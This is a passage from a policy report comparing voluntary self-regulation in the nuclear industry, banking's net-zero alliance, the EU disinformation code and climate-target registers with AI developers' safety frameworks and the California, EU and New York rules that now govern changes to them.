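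In 1993 the campaign group Public Citizen compared secret INPO reports with the NRC's public ones. It found a range of problems that the NRC had apparently neither investigated nor made public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*. Two years earlier, GAO had found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. These findings don't directly conflict, because an agency can do all its own inspections and still miss problems.

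Critics also doubted the regulator's independence. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". The Union of Concerned Scientists has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it. The objection is reasonable because INPO's board consists mainly of utility executives, though INPO did help to force out executives at a member company.

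### Whether the conditions still hold

The Deepwater Horizon commission thought the oil industry could adapt INPO's model but not copy it. Nuclear utilities ran a limited number of fixed sites with a few known designs, under close regulation. Oil companies were more varied, worked in changing locations and had technical secrets to protect from competitors. The commission also insisted that such a body could only supplement a regulator. It cited a voluntary programme, begun in 2004, under which large investment banks assessed their own risks. The government ended that programme during the 2008 financial crisis and called it "fundamentally flawed".

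The lack of competition for customers may have mattered more for starting INPO than for keeping it going. Many states later opened electricity generation to competition, but the utilities stayed in INPO. By then they had decades of experience with it, and NEIL gave them a strong reason not to leave.

Camacho reports that by April 2026, only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined the reactor suppliers' programme run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO was in talks with others, and one, Oklo, hoped to join within the year. Most of these companies have never built a reactor, and some have designs very different from the large plants INPO is used to.

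The NRC, meanwhile, was planning fewer inspections of existing plants. Its chair, Ho Nieh, justified the reduction by citing the industry's strong safety culture and called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Even if so, INPO's inspections led to little change at Peach Bottom until the NRC stepped in. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the start-ups, told Camacho that the company could not fully commit to INPO's framework until it knew how the NRC would oversee small reactors.

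## The banks' net-zero alliance, which loosened its rules and then closed

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a climate pact backed by the United Nations, lasted from April 2021 to October 2025. Nuclear utilities risked losing their property insurance if they left INPO, but banks faced no such penalty for leaving the alliance. For four American banks, leaving ended an official review. The alliance relaxed its main rule in spring 2025, after its largest American members had gone, but three large European banks still left within four months.

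### What the banks promised

UNEP FI, the finance arm of the UN Environment Programme, launched the alliance on 21 April 2021 with 43 banks. Each promised to bring the emissions from its lending and investments into line with net zero by 2050. Most of these emissions come from the companies a bank finances, so the bank would have to lend less to polluters or get them to pollute less. According to UNEP FI's *43 banks launch Net Zero Banking Alliance*, a new member had 18 months to set targets for 2030 and 2050, and 36 months to set targets for all or most of nine carbon-intensive sectors, such as coal, steel and transport.

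Banks chose their own targets and reported their own progress. The alliance could remove a bank that did not report, but it was unclear whether a bank that missed its targets would face any sanction, according to *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024).

The alliance had 140 members by January 2024, and that March they voted to tighten the rules so that targets would also cover capital markets work, in which a bank helps clients issue shares and bonds. For some banks, this work was the largest source of the emissions attributed to them (UNEP FI, 2024). Members had until 1 November 2025 to review their existing targets and include this work.

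The new text also made 1.5°C of warming the explicit minimum standard for targets. The first version had tied targets to the Paris Agreement's temperature goals, which UNEP FI's *Guidelines for Climate Target Setting for Banks* (2021) summarised as keeping warming well below 2°C while striving for 1.5°C.

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance let banks miss even its strictest requirements if they explained why. Its *Guidelines for Climate Target Setting for Banks* (2024) used "shall" to mean "mandatory, on a comply-or-explain basis".

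### How three banks got their way in 2022 without leaving

The alliance belonged to a larger coalition of financial firms, the Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero (GFANZ), led by the former central banker Mark Carney. GFANZ required its member alliances to partner with Race to Zero, a UN-backed campaign that accredits climate pledges. In June 2022 Race to Zero added an explicit requirement to phase out fossil fuels whose emissions are not captured.

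JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Bank of America threatened to leave, according to people quoted in American Banker's *Bankers told they can ignore binding fossil-finance restrictions*. Race to Zero then softened its wording to require only that members "independently find their own route" to the 1.5°C goal. In October the banking alliance's chair, Tracey McDermott, told members that Race to Zero could not impose requirements on them in any case.

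Later that month GFANZ dropped the requirement to partner with Race to Zero. It said it needed flexibility because its members work in heavily regulated industries in 50 jurisdictions. *Mark Carney-led grouping drops U.N. climate initiative requirement* (Binnie and Kerber, 2022) quotes an analyst at the campaign group Reclaim Finance who thought GFANZ was "giving in to their Wall Street members". The timing supports the analyst, since the regulation was not new and the threats had come only weeks before.

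### The American departures and the new rule

Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo, Citigroup and Bank of America left the alliance in December 2024. Morgan Stanley followed on 2 January 2025 and JPMorgan a few days later. Three American members remained, all small, according to GTR's *Six big US banks pull out of Net Zero Banking Alliance*. Canada's largest banks then left too.

The alliance shrank from 144 members in October 2024 to 128 by mid-April 2025, a loss of about a tenth. Its members' combined assets fell by more than a third, from $74 trillion to $47 trillion, according to ESG Today's *Net Zero Banking Alliance Drops Requirement to Align Financing with 1.5°C*.

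On 15 April the alliance announced that its remaining members had voted to relax the rules. The chair, Shargiil Bashir, said that support was 90 per cent. The table compares the 2024 text with the Net-Zero Banking Alliance's *Guidance for Climate Target Setting for Banks* (2025).

| Matter | April 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature goal | Targets "shall at a minimum align with" a 1.5°C limit on warming | Targets "should align with the goals of the Paris Agreement", meaning "well below 2°C, striving for 1.5°C" |
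| First targets | Banks "shall set, at a minimum, a 2030 (or sooner) and 2050 target" | Banks "are recommended to set a 2030 and a 2050 target" |
| Latest date for the intermediate target | 2030 | 2030 or five years ahead, whichever is later |
| Capital markets | Existing targets reviewed by 1 November 2025 | Targets "should" cover them, with no deadline |
| Force of the document | Comply or explain | Members "are encouraged" to use it |

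The change of verb matters more than the change of temperature goal. The new goal was close to the one the banks had started with in 2021, but the wording had gone from "shall" in 2021 to "are recommended to". On the scale Zhu uses for AI frameworks, that is a drop from the strongest level to the weakest.

Furness (2025) reports in *Net Zero Banking Alliance drops 1.5 target* that Bashir told Reuters the alliance wanted to reflect the slow pace of change in the real economy. This is a real problem for banks, because a bank whose clients are slow to cut emissions will miss its target unless it stops lending to them. But the old rule already allowed for this by letting a bank explain why it had fallen behind. The alliance also offered an independent review to any member that asked for one, but an optional review doesn't replace a rule that applied to everyone.

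### Political attack, cost and the power to leave

Pressure from Republican officials best explains when the American banks left. A Texas law bars public bodies from contracting with companies that boycott the oil and gas industries. In October 2023 the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, began reviewing banks that belonged to the alliance. His office must approve most public bond offerings in Texas before they can close, and BNN Bloomberg's *Wall Street Banks Cleared by Texas After Exiting Climate Group* (2025) notes that the banks were major underwriters there. Hours after JPMorgan left, Paxton announced that his office would close the last of its reviews of the four departing banks. He explicitly linked the closures to the banks' departures in the Texas Attorney General's *Following Attorney General Ken Paxton's Urging, All US Based Major Banks Withdraw*.

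The banks had put up with these reviews for more than a year, though, and left only after Donald Trump won the November 2024 election. They gave no official reasons. They may have expected federal agencies to join the attack, or no longer seen any political benefit in staying.

The antitrust threat came from a separate group of 18 state attorneys general, who were investigating whether the six banks had broken competition or consumer protection law by adopting net-zero policies. In March 2025 they closed only the Wells Fargo investigation. *Attorney General Griffin Announces End of Investigation*, from the Arkansas Attorney General, explains that Wells Fargo had dropped its 2030 sector targets as well as leaving the alliance. The group kept investigating the other five banks, which had left the alliance but had not publicly given up their goals. Texas had also joined this group, which required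 more than the departure from the alliance that Texas had accepted when acting alone.

The alliance seems to have taken the legal risk seriously. In a 2024 footnote, it wrote that banks "should not" inappropriately share commercially sensitive information. In 2025 it changed this to "must not", while turning most of its other requirements into recommendations.

David Levy and Rami Kaplan, who study business and climate policy, interviewed more than 80 executives at financial institutions, activist groups and oil and gas companies. In Currency's *Banks retreat from climate change commitments* (2025), they argue that politics mattered less than the fact that fossil fuels remained too profitable to give up. European banks that cut their lending to the industry lost business to competitors, and bank loans to oil and gas companies reached a three-year high of $869 billion in 2024. Membership in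 the alliance had also stopped helping banks' reputations, because activists used it to accuse members of hypocrisy.

Levy and Kaplan also say that the climate alliances adopted standards calling for timelines to end fossil fuel finance entirely, but that doesn't fit the banks' own rules. Race to Zero tried and failed to introduce something similar in 2022, and the 2024 guidelines listed a fossil fuel policy only as something a bank's plan "may include". The capital markets deadline of November 2025 is a more plausible example of membership becoming more burdensome, especially for investment banks, but no departing bank cited it.

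### Whether members lent differently

If the targets were already costly, members would have been turning away profitable business. Sastry and colleagues tested this with the European Central Bank's credit registry, which records nearly every euro-area loan to a firm that has borrowed more than €25,000 from the lending bank. Of the 331 banking groups in the registry, 34 had joined the alliance. These members had average assets of €446 billion, against about €30 billion for the others, and lent a greater share of their money to mining, which in this study includes coal, oil and gas.

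A simple comparison of members with non-members would therefore mislead. The study uses a triple difference, which adds a further step to the method that researchers used for chemical plants:

effect of joining = (members' change − non-members' change, in targeted sectors) − (members' change − non-members' change, in other sectors)

Suppose members' lending to the sectors they had targeted grew two percentage points less than non-members' lending. If members' lending to every other sector also grew two points less, the estimated effect is zero, because the members were just lending less overall. In some versions, Sastry and colleagues also compared loans from members and non-members to the same firm in the same year, which removes most of the effect of changes in how much the firm wanted to borrow.

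Researchers found no sign that alliance members lent less to the sectors they had promised to decarbonise. The 95 per cent confidence interval rules out an effect larger than 2.6 per cent, or 4.0 per cent for mining. Members did not charge polluters higher interest or finance more renewable power projects than other banks did. Their borrowers were no more likely to set climate targets and did not significantly reduce their verified emissions.

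Members did gain a higher overall rating for environmental and social conduct from the ratings company MSCI. It rose by more than half a notch after they joined, where a full notch is the step from AA to AAA.

The study followed banks for at most three years after they joined, and their first targets were for 2030, so some may have been planning to act later. It also covers only banks based in the euro area, so it can't show what the American members did. Even with these limits, it weakens the argument that banks left because of the cost. At least in Europe, their promises had not yet cost them much, although they may have left because they expected the cost to rise.

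Making the rule optional also looks less damaging to the climate than critics feared, because the rule had barely changed lending while it was mandatory.

### Loosening the rule did not save the alliance

Departures paused after the vote in April, according to Trade Treasury Payments. But HSBC left in July, Barclays on 1 August and UBS on 7 August. Although the alliance listed 126 banks in early August, only two fewer than in April, it was again losing some of its biggest members. Bashir had hoped the new rules would attract more banks, but there is no sign that any of the large American ones came back.

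The looser rule also led a member to leave the alliance. GTR's *Net Zero Banking Alliance backpedals on climate goals* reports that Triodos, a Dutch bank that specialises in sustainable lending, announced its exit on the day of the vote and called the new text "watered down".

HSBC's *Statement on the Net Zero Banking Alliance* (2025) and UBS (2025) gave almost the same explanation for leaving, that the alliance had helped banks set their first targets and that this work was well advanced. Both also mentioned that many of their peers had left. Barclays was more direct, saying in a statement quoted by Argus Media that without most of the global banks, the alliance "no longer has the membership to support our transition". None of the three large European banks blamed strict rules, which were optional by then.

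HSBC had another motive that it did not mention. According to ESG Today's *HSBC Exits Net Zero Banking Alliance*, the bank had begun reviewing its interim targets for high-emitting industries earlier in the year because the world was decarbonising more slowly than it had expected. But under the April text, HSBC could have relaxed those targets and stayed in the alliance.

The alliance's concession seems to have addressed the wrong problem. The American banks had left because membership itself made them a target, and a softer rule did not change that. For the European banks, much of the value of membership came from having the other big banks in the alliance, and the vote could not bring them back. A few large members of a voluntary alliance can get the standard lowered for everyone by threatening to leave, as they did in 2022, and can still leave later. A competitor clause, by contrast, lowers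 only one AI company's safeguards.

On 27 August 2025 the alliance paused its work and asked members to vote on ending membership altogether. It closed on 3 October. UNEP FI has since issued a fourth version of the guidance, which is optional for banks.

Many departing banks said they would keep their own climate goals, but Wells Fargo dropped its sector targets within about three months of leaving. *Global banks stall on climate action despite net zero promises, report finds* (2025), from the TPI Centre at the London School of Economics, describes "little progress or weakened action" among the banks it assessed.

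### An outside register of lapsed pledges

The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) writes a standard for corporate climate targets and checks each company's targets against it, rather than leaving companies to judge their own. Only three of the 34 alliance members in the study by Sastry and colleagues had put their targets through this check.

A company first signs a letter committing to set targets. It then has 24 months to develop targets that meet SBTi's criteria, as ArcaMax explains. If SBTi approves them, the company publishes them and must have them checked again every five years, or they expire. SBTi updates its public list of companies every Thursday. When a company misses its deadline, SBTi keeps its name on the list and labels it "commitment removed". edie's *SBTi names and shames big-name food businesses* reports that companies with this label include JBS, the world's largest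 meat producer, and Yum Brands, which owns KFC.

The largest batch of removals came from a campaign called Business Ambition for 1.5°C, which 1,045 companies joined between 2019 and 2021. SBTi's *Final campaign evaluation report published, including commitments removed* (2024) covers 971 of them. By March 2024, 84 per cent had set a target of some kind. On 7 March, SBTi removed the net-zero commitments of 239 companies. About 60 per cent of those companies had approved near-term targets and had failed only on the longer-term promise. Stone, in *'Commitment removed'*, names Microsoft, Unilever and Diageo among the companies that lost a commitment in that period.

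The label therefore does not distinguish a company that never produced a target from one that has a target for 2030 but could not work out how to reach net zero. About half of the companies that answered SBTi's survey said that emissions from their suppliers and customers, which they do not directly control, were an obstacle to setting net-zero targets.

SBTi's figures show that the register records failures reliably, but they are much weaker evidence that it prevents them. The threat of the label may have pushed some of the 84 per cent to finish their targets on time, but these companies had volunteered for an ambitious campaign, and SBTi did not compare them with similar companies that faced no deadline. The evaluation also covers only whether companies set targets, not whether they cut emissions.

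The register at least keeps a lapsed promise visible. The banks' alliance made its requirements optional for everyone, so a member that ignored them was no longer breaking a rule. The Seoul commitments on AI fall between the two. METR lists the signatories that never published a framework, but it is an outside observer and cannot remove their pledges.

SBTi also held to its temperature standard for longer. In March 2025, four weeks before the banks' vote, it said that it would not validate the net-zero claims of companies that abandoned the 1.5°C goal, according to *Climate Target Watchdog Keeps 1.5C Goal as Global Support Wavers* (Schwartzkopff, 2025). Companies that disliked this could leave but, unlike the banks, could not vote to change the standard. SBTi can still change course on its own. In a strategic plan of May 2026, it described a shift away from being an "ambition setter", which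 Thommessen's *Science Based Target initiative (SBTi)* calls a significant repositioning.

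## The European disinformation code, where platforms dropped promises before they became binding

Under the European Union's code on disinformation, each company chooses which promises to sign and can later sign fewer, whereas the banks had to hold a vote to loosen their rules, and the result applied to every member. In January 2025, less than six months before the code's promises became subject to yearly audits, the large platforms dropped almost a third of them. They made the deepest cuts to promises about working with fact-checkers.

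### Signing one line at a time

Online platforms, technology companies and advertisers agreed on the first Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018. Signatories could already choose which of its commitments to make. Microsoft agreed to comply with "the specific commitments it signs on" in the form it used to join, *EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2019).

The European Commission, the EU's executive, published a critical assessment of this version in September 2020, according to a Latvian history of the code from the State Language Centre. In May 2021 it issued guidance meant to fix the code's shortcomings. This led to a much more detailed code in June 2022, with 44 commitments divided into 128 measures. Its 34 original signatories included Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter, as well as fact-checkers and campaign groups.

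Each signatory fills in a subscription document that lists the code's measures. The company marks which measures it accepts and for which services, and gives a reason for refusing the others. Google, for example, accepts one measure on researchers' access to data for YouTube but not for its search engine, which has no user accounts that post content.

The largest platforms must report on their commitments every six months. They answer set questions in writing and supply figures, broken down by EU country where possible. Under one measure, a platform states how many researchers applied for data and how many it accepted. Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit that has signed the code, notes in its brief *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* that these reports were the only source of such figures.

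### What the audits changed

According to its preamble, the 2022 code was meant to become a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. *Disinformation code needs formal place under DSA, regulators say* (Kroet, 2024) reported that national regulators were urging the platforms to request this change. The signatories did so in October 2024. The Commission and a board of national regulators approved the request on 13 February 2025, and the change took effect on 1 July, according to the press release *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation*.

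Signing the code is still voluntary. But an independent auditor now checks every year whether the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, have kept the commitments they signed. After a negative finding, a platform has a month to address the auditor's recommendations.

The Commission also considers the code when it judges whether a platform has done enough to reduce the risks covered by the DSA. It explained that "full adherence" may count as an appropriate safeguard. Adherence does not guarantee that a platform has complied with the law. The Commission made the same point about a similar code on hate speech, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission officially integrates Code of Conduct on countering hate speech*.

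These rules give a platform a reason to sign fewer commitments, because the annual audit covers only those it has accepted. The Commission can still ask why a company refused a commitment. In Democracy Reporting International's reading of the law, the company must then show that its alternative works at least as well. For most companies, that is probably a less immediate concern than a yearly audit. The reward for signing is also uncertain, because the Commission promised credit only for full adherence and no large platform had signed every commitment.

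### What the platforms dropped

Twitter, by then owned by Elon Musk, left the code altogether in 2023, but this did not exempt it from the law. eucrim's *Signatories and Commission Assess Strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation* reports that Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, responded that fighting disinformation would be a legal obligation from 25 August that year.

The other large platforms stayed in the code but submitted shorter lists of promises between 13 and 20 January 2025. Democracy Reporting International compared these with the 2022 lists, counting each service separately. The table shows its figures totalled by company.

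| Company | Services counted | Measures in 2022 | Measures in 2025 | Change | Fact-checking measures in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | LinkedIn, Bing, Microsoft Advertising | 223 | 101 | −55% | None |
| TikTok | TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% | Most, on a condition |
| Google | Search, YouTube, Google Advertising | 216 | 155 | −28% | None |
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger | 292 | 253 | −13% | Most, under review |
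| Total | 11 | 845 | 581 | −31% | |

The cuts were uneven across the code. The next table shows how many measures the average service had signed in each part.

| Part of the code | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for fact-checkers | 6.6 | 2.4 | −64% |
| Political advertising | 9.5 | 4.3 | −55% |
| Support for researchers | 7.5 | 3.5 | −52% |
| Keeping advertising money from disinformation | 6.6 | 4.1 | −38% |
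| Tools for users | 10.0 | 6.7 | −33% |
| Monitoring of the code | 12.3 | 10.0 | −19% |
| Shared website for reports | 14.0 | 12.3 | −12% |
| Action against fake accounts and other manipulation | 4.3 | 3.8 | −11% |
| Task-force of signatories | 6.0 | 5.7 | −5% |

The headline figure of 31 per cent understates how much the platforms dropped. Three parts of the code (the monitoring, the website and the task-force) cover how the code is run, and the platforms kept most of the measures in them. Excluding those parts, the average service went from 44.5 measures to 24.8, a cut of 44 per cent. More than half of the measures that remain are administrative.

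A few of the dropped measures had expired, such as the duty to file a first report in early 2023. Democracy Reporting International also gets some details wrong. For example, it says TikTok left the commitment to give users tools based on fact-checks, but TikTok had kept one of that commitment's three measures. Neither problem is large enough to change the overall conclusion.

Platforms that sign up to the fact-checking part of the code agree to cooperate with fact-checkers and support them financially, use their work in every EU country and language, and give them the data they need. Google and Microsoft withdrew from all of it. Meta (2025) kept nearly all of it for Facebook and Instagram, but wrote that it would "keep under review" whether to make changes as its practices evolved.

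TikTok (2025) accepted most of these measures "on the condition that other Signatories providing similar services do likewise". This condition works like the competitor clauses in AI frameworks, except that it includes no test of risk. Two days earlier, Google had refused every fact-checking measure for YouTube, an obviously similar service, so TikTok could have argued that its condition had failed before it signed.

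### The reasons in the forms

The most direct evidence that the audits caused some of the cuts comes from Microsoft's LinkedIn (2025). It refused a measure on advertising policy, though it promised to "abide by the spirit of the Measure". One reason it gave was that words such as "meaningful" were open to interpretation, while an auditor would require explicit limits. As an example, it said it had to turn the DSA's requirement to act "without undue delay" into a fixed time limit, even though a reasonable delay depends on the circumstances. It also complained that auditors reported trivial faults, which its management then had to address.

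Other companies had similar worries. Meta wrote that it was unclear how an auditor would judge commitments that depend on outside partners. Microsoft refused a measure on funding research for Bing because it was not clear enough "to be auditable".

Democracy Reporting International replies that the code is more specific than the DSA and therefore easier to audit. This is true of the figures that companies must report, but less so of words like "meaningful". LinkedIn had a real problem, but leaving was not the only solution. Clearer wording would have made the promise easier to audit, and the code has a procedure for telling the task-force that a measure needs to change, which Google quotes in its March 2026 report.

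A company that writes its own rules can respond to the same pressure by making them vaguer, as xAI may have done, but a platform cannot rewrite the shared European code. It must either accept how an auditor interprets a vague measure or refuse to sign.

For fact-checking, the companies relied mainly on other, weaker reasons. Microsoft said that Bing does not host users' posts, so there is nothing to attach a fact-check to. But Bing was the same kind of service in 2022, when Microsoft signed some of these measures and signing had different consequences.

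LinkedIn argued that fact-checking was out of proportion to the platform's risks, which it rated "Low" after safeguards. Democracy Reporting International found this inconsistent with LinkedIn's 2024 risk assessment, which rated election misinformation "high". The ratings could both be right if the higher one describes the risk before safeguards. But the assessment lists work with outside fact-checkers among those safeguards, so a low remaining risk is a weak reason to stop promising that work.

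Google (2025) wrote that the fact-checking commitments were not a "relevant, pertinent and practicable" way for Search and YouTube to reduce the risk, and that both services offered users other methods of judging accuracy. Google did not name these methods in its form, so readers cannot tell whether they are an equivalent replacement.

Two other large cuts are easier to justify because other laws were taking over part of the work. Every platform withdrew from the commitment to fund an independent body to vet researchers seeking data. Google feared a conflict with the DSA, under which the Commission was preparing its own rules on data access. Google and TikTok withdrew from the whole section on political advertising because they already banned such adverts or were about to, ahead of a new EU law on them.

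Democracy Reporting International answers that a platform that bans political adverts still has to define them and catch people who evade the ban. It had found people evading TikTok's ban during elections in Romania. TikTok said it would "endeavour" to keep publishing its enforcement figures. Google had announced its ban but had not yet fully left the political advertising business.

The forms are a better record of changes than most that AI companies publish, because a dropped measure stays on the form with a refusal beside it. They still do not reliably show which refusals are new. Microsoft marked some of Bing's older refusals "Unchanged", but Google replaced its 2022 form without separating old refusals from new ones, so readers had to compare both versions to see what Google had withdrawn.

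### Politics as another explanation

On 7 January, the same month as the audits, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, as described by Lacourt (2025), in *[US] Meta terminates its fact-checking programme*. Fact-checking had become politically awkward for American companies. Donald Trump was about to return to office, and Democracy Reporting International expected his administration to press Europe for weaker rules.

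Politics probably made fact-checking easier to drop, but it explains less well which companies cut the most. Meta had just abandoned fact-checkers in the United States, yet it kept nearly all of its European fact-checking commitments. Microsoft made the deepest cuts and wrote at length about audits. The audits better explain why the cuts were so broad.

However, companies sometimes accept a code that will be audited. In the same week, Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok, YouTube and even X (formerly Twitter) accepted an updated code on hate speech, according to EUbusiness' *Social media giants sign up to strengthened EU code of conduct* (2025). Auditors check that code every year too, but one of its central promises, to review at least two thirds of hate speech notices within 24 hours, is much easier to audit than a promise to be "meaningful". The platforms probably had to do most of this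 work anyway, because much hate speech is illegal in Europe. Acting against disinformation, most of which is legal, brings them more cost and more controversy.

### Since the code became auditable

The first full year under audit ended only on 30 June 2026, so the evidence so far comes mostly from companies' own reports and fact-checkers rather than audit findings.

The platforms' first reports since the change suggest that the shorter lists have lasted. LinkedIn's *Report March 2026* (2026), which covers the second half of 2025, still uses the January 2025 list. TikTok wrote in January 2025 that it aimed to sign a measure on advertising policy "when practicable to do so", but its 2026 report still lists the measure as unsigned.

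Fact-checkers have seen little improvement. *Accountability in name only* (July 2026) surveyed expert fact-checkers in 21 EU countries and compared their answers with the platforms' reports. It found that fact-checkers remained "largely peripheral" and had little insight into how their work affected platforms' decisions. Fact-checkers are well placed to know whether a platform tells them what it does with their work, though they are not neutral, since they have an interest in a larger role and many depend on platforms for money.

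The audits may be lenient. Experts interviewed for Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation is now part of the DSA* warned that platforms have some room to set the benchmarks auditors will judge them against.

Direct pressure from the regulator has produced more specific promises. Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, describes commitments by TikTok on advertising transparency, including new tools for finding particular adverts. TikTok has between two and twelve months to carry them out, and the Commission is monitoring its progress. A year earlier, TikTok had refused the code's measures on searchable collections of political adverts. The newer commitments differ in scope from those measures, but they have deadlines and TikTok cannot drop them by submitting another form.

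### Fewer promises, but firmer ones?

The cuts of 2025 may show that companies sign demanding promises that nobody can enforce, then withdraw when the promises become enforceable. A more charitable reading is that the companies exchanged a long list of loose promises for a shorter list that they expect to keep.

The second reading has some support, because platforms often failed to keep their old promises. Mündges and Park (2024), in *But did they really*, found that the platforms had only partly met their reporting duties in early 2023. According to The Journal's *Major internet companies not doing enough to combat misinformation, report finds*, another review of those reports judged 55 per cent of the written answers missing or incomplete. EFCSN, a European network of fact-checkers, complained in *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) that some platforms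 that had ignored commitments for years were now formally abandoning them. If so, dropping the commitments changed less in practice than it did on paper.

But a shorter list is an improvement only if the remaining promises are firm, and there is little sign that they are in the parts that matter most. Meta and TikTok attached conditions to their fact-checking commitments, and any platform can still revise its list after discussing it with the task-force. The withdrawals also removed a basis for criticism. While a platform was signed up to a measure, even one it wasn't following, fact-checkers could point to its failure to comply, as they did in their reports.

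The less charitable reading therefore fits fact-checking best, since no other law replaced those commitments and the companies gave weak reasons for leaving. The more charitable one is more plausible for researchers' access to data and political advertising, where binding rules were coming. In both cases, the law made it unusually easy for platforms to drop commitments, because it required audits of their promises but let them choose which promises to make.

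## Laws and outside reviewers that now bear on AI frameworks

California and the European Union now require the largest AI developers to have a risk framework and to explain any changes they make to it. Each company still writes its own framework, so it can usually weaken that framework without breaking the law.

Outside checks on companies that weaken their safety frameworks vary in strength. The strongest allow an outsider to refuse or reverse the change. Weaker checks can expose the change, because an outsider may tell the public something the company has not. The weakest only put the new text and the company's explanation on file. Only the European Commission clearly has a legal power that could stop a company from weakening its framework, and it does not appear to have used that power on a framework.

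### California's thirty days

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, explains that these developers must write, publish and comply with a framework, and review it at least once a year. If they make a "material modification", they must publish the new text with a justification within 30 days.

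SB 53 sets no standard for the justification. It also does not define "material modification", as Zhu points out, so the company is the first to decide whether a change counts. The company does not have to list its changes individually either, which may be why Zhu found no fall in silent changes after the law took effect.

Suppose a company has promised outside tests before every release but has no time for them before a launch next week. If it launches anyway, it breaks its own framework and therefore the law. If it first changes the promise to "we may commission outside tests", the launch complies with the framework then in force. On a plain reading of the law, the company could publish the change up to 30 days after making it, when the model is already on sale.

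SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, and large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. The ban covers blog posts and safety reports as well as the framework, but it exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company with a vague framework will find that exemption easier to use. OpenAI, for example, called its framework's text ambiguous when a watchdog accused it of breaking the law over GPT-5.3-Codex.

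Penalties depend on the severity of the violation and can reach $1 million per violation, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. That maximum is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered by the strictest duties. The embarrassment of losing a case would probably hurt the company more than the fine. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and he does not appear to have brought a case under the law by early December 2026.

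The protection for employees may be more useful than the fines, because outsiders can compare versions of a framework but can't see whether the company ran the tests it promised. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that employees may report violations of SB 53 to the Attorney General or federal regulators without retaliation. Companies must also maintain anonymous reporting channels, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

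Therefore, if a company announces that it is weakening its framework, SB 53 only puts the change on record. The law gives employees and the Attorney General a way to expose a company that ignores the framework in force, but nobody can use the law to stop the company from changing that framework.

### The European code and the AI Office

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce what it calls systemic risks. They can show they comply by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. According to Zhu, a company that signs must assess its framework at least every twelve months. Each update needs a change log stating how and why the framework changed. The company must give the update within five business days to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

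This is faster than California's rule, but the information goes to a regulator rather than the public. The code requires companies to publish summaries of their frameworks only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so some change logs may never become public. However, the yearly assessment must cover whether the company has followed its framework and give reasons for any lapse. A company that had ignored a promise of outside audits, as OpenAI reportedly did before 2025, would have to tell the Office.

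Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents, test models itself and order companies to reduce risks. If necessary, it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission could not fine a company just for changing "will" to "may" in its framework, because these powers enforce the Act, not the company's own wording. But if a revision left a systemic risk without adequate safeguards, the Commission could order the company to restore them. No American law described here lets the government block a revision because its safeguards are inadequate. There is no sign yet of a public Commission decision of this kind.

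Companies can also easily avoid the code's duties, because signing is voluntary. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that has not signed must still comply with the Act, but it doesn't have to give the Office a change log.

A signatory's change log may not help the Office much either. Zhu argues that a log need only describe changes by type, so a vague line would probably be enough. But the Office receives every version, so it can compare the texts itself.

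### New York, the White House and proposals for federal law

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, where California usually allows 15 days, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. It also sets up an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. That office may be better placed than a state prosecutor to notice a change in a framework, but companies still write the rules they have to follow, so RAISE, like California's law, will mostly record weakenings rather than prevent them.

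The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the accord includes a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI.

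Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, on 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before the standards are settled. The chemical industry's audits have a similar weakness, since an auditor there can certify a sound procedure without asking what it achieves. The accord does not let the new auditors stop a company from weakening its framework. Their ability to expose the change will depend on whether they may publish their findings and whether they check the company against its old promises as well as its current ones.

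The House science committee held a briefing on losses of control over AI on 15 September, with Anthropic, OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face. In his second essay on pacing, Amodei gave what he called an "early outline" of a possible federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement" (AI that improves itself without people), and controls on the pace of development. A law like this could prevent some weakening of the frameworks, because a company cannot revise a statute. It was still only a proposal in early December.

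### Two documents at the same company

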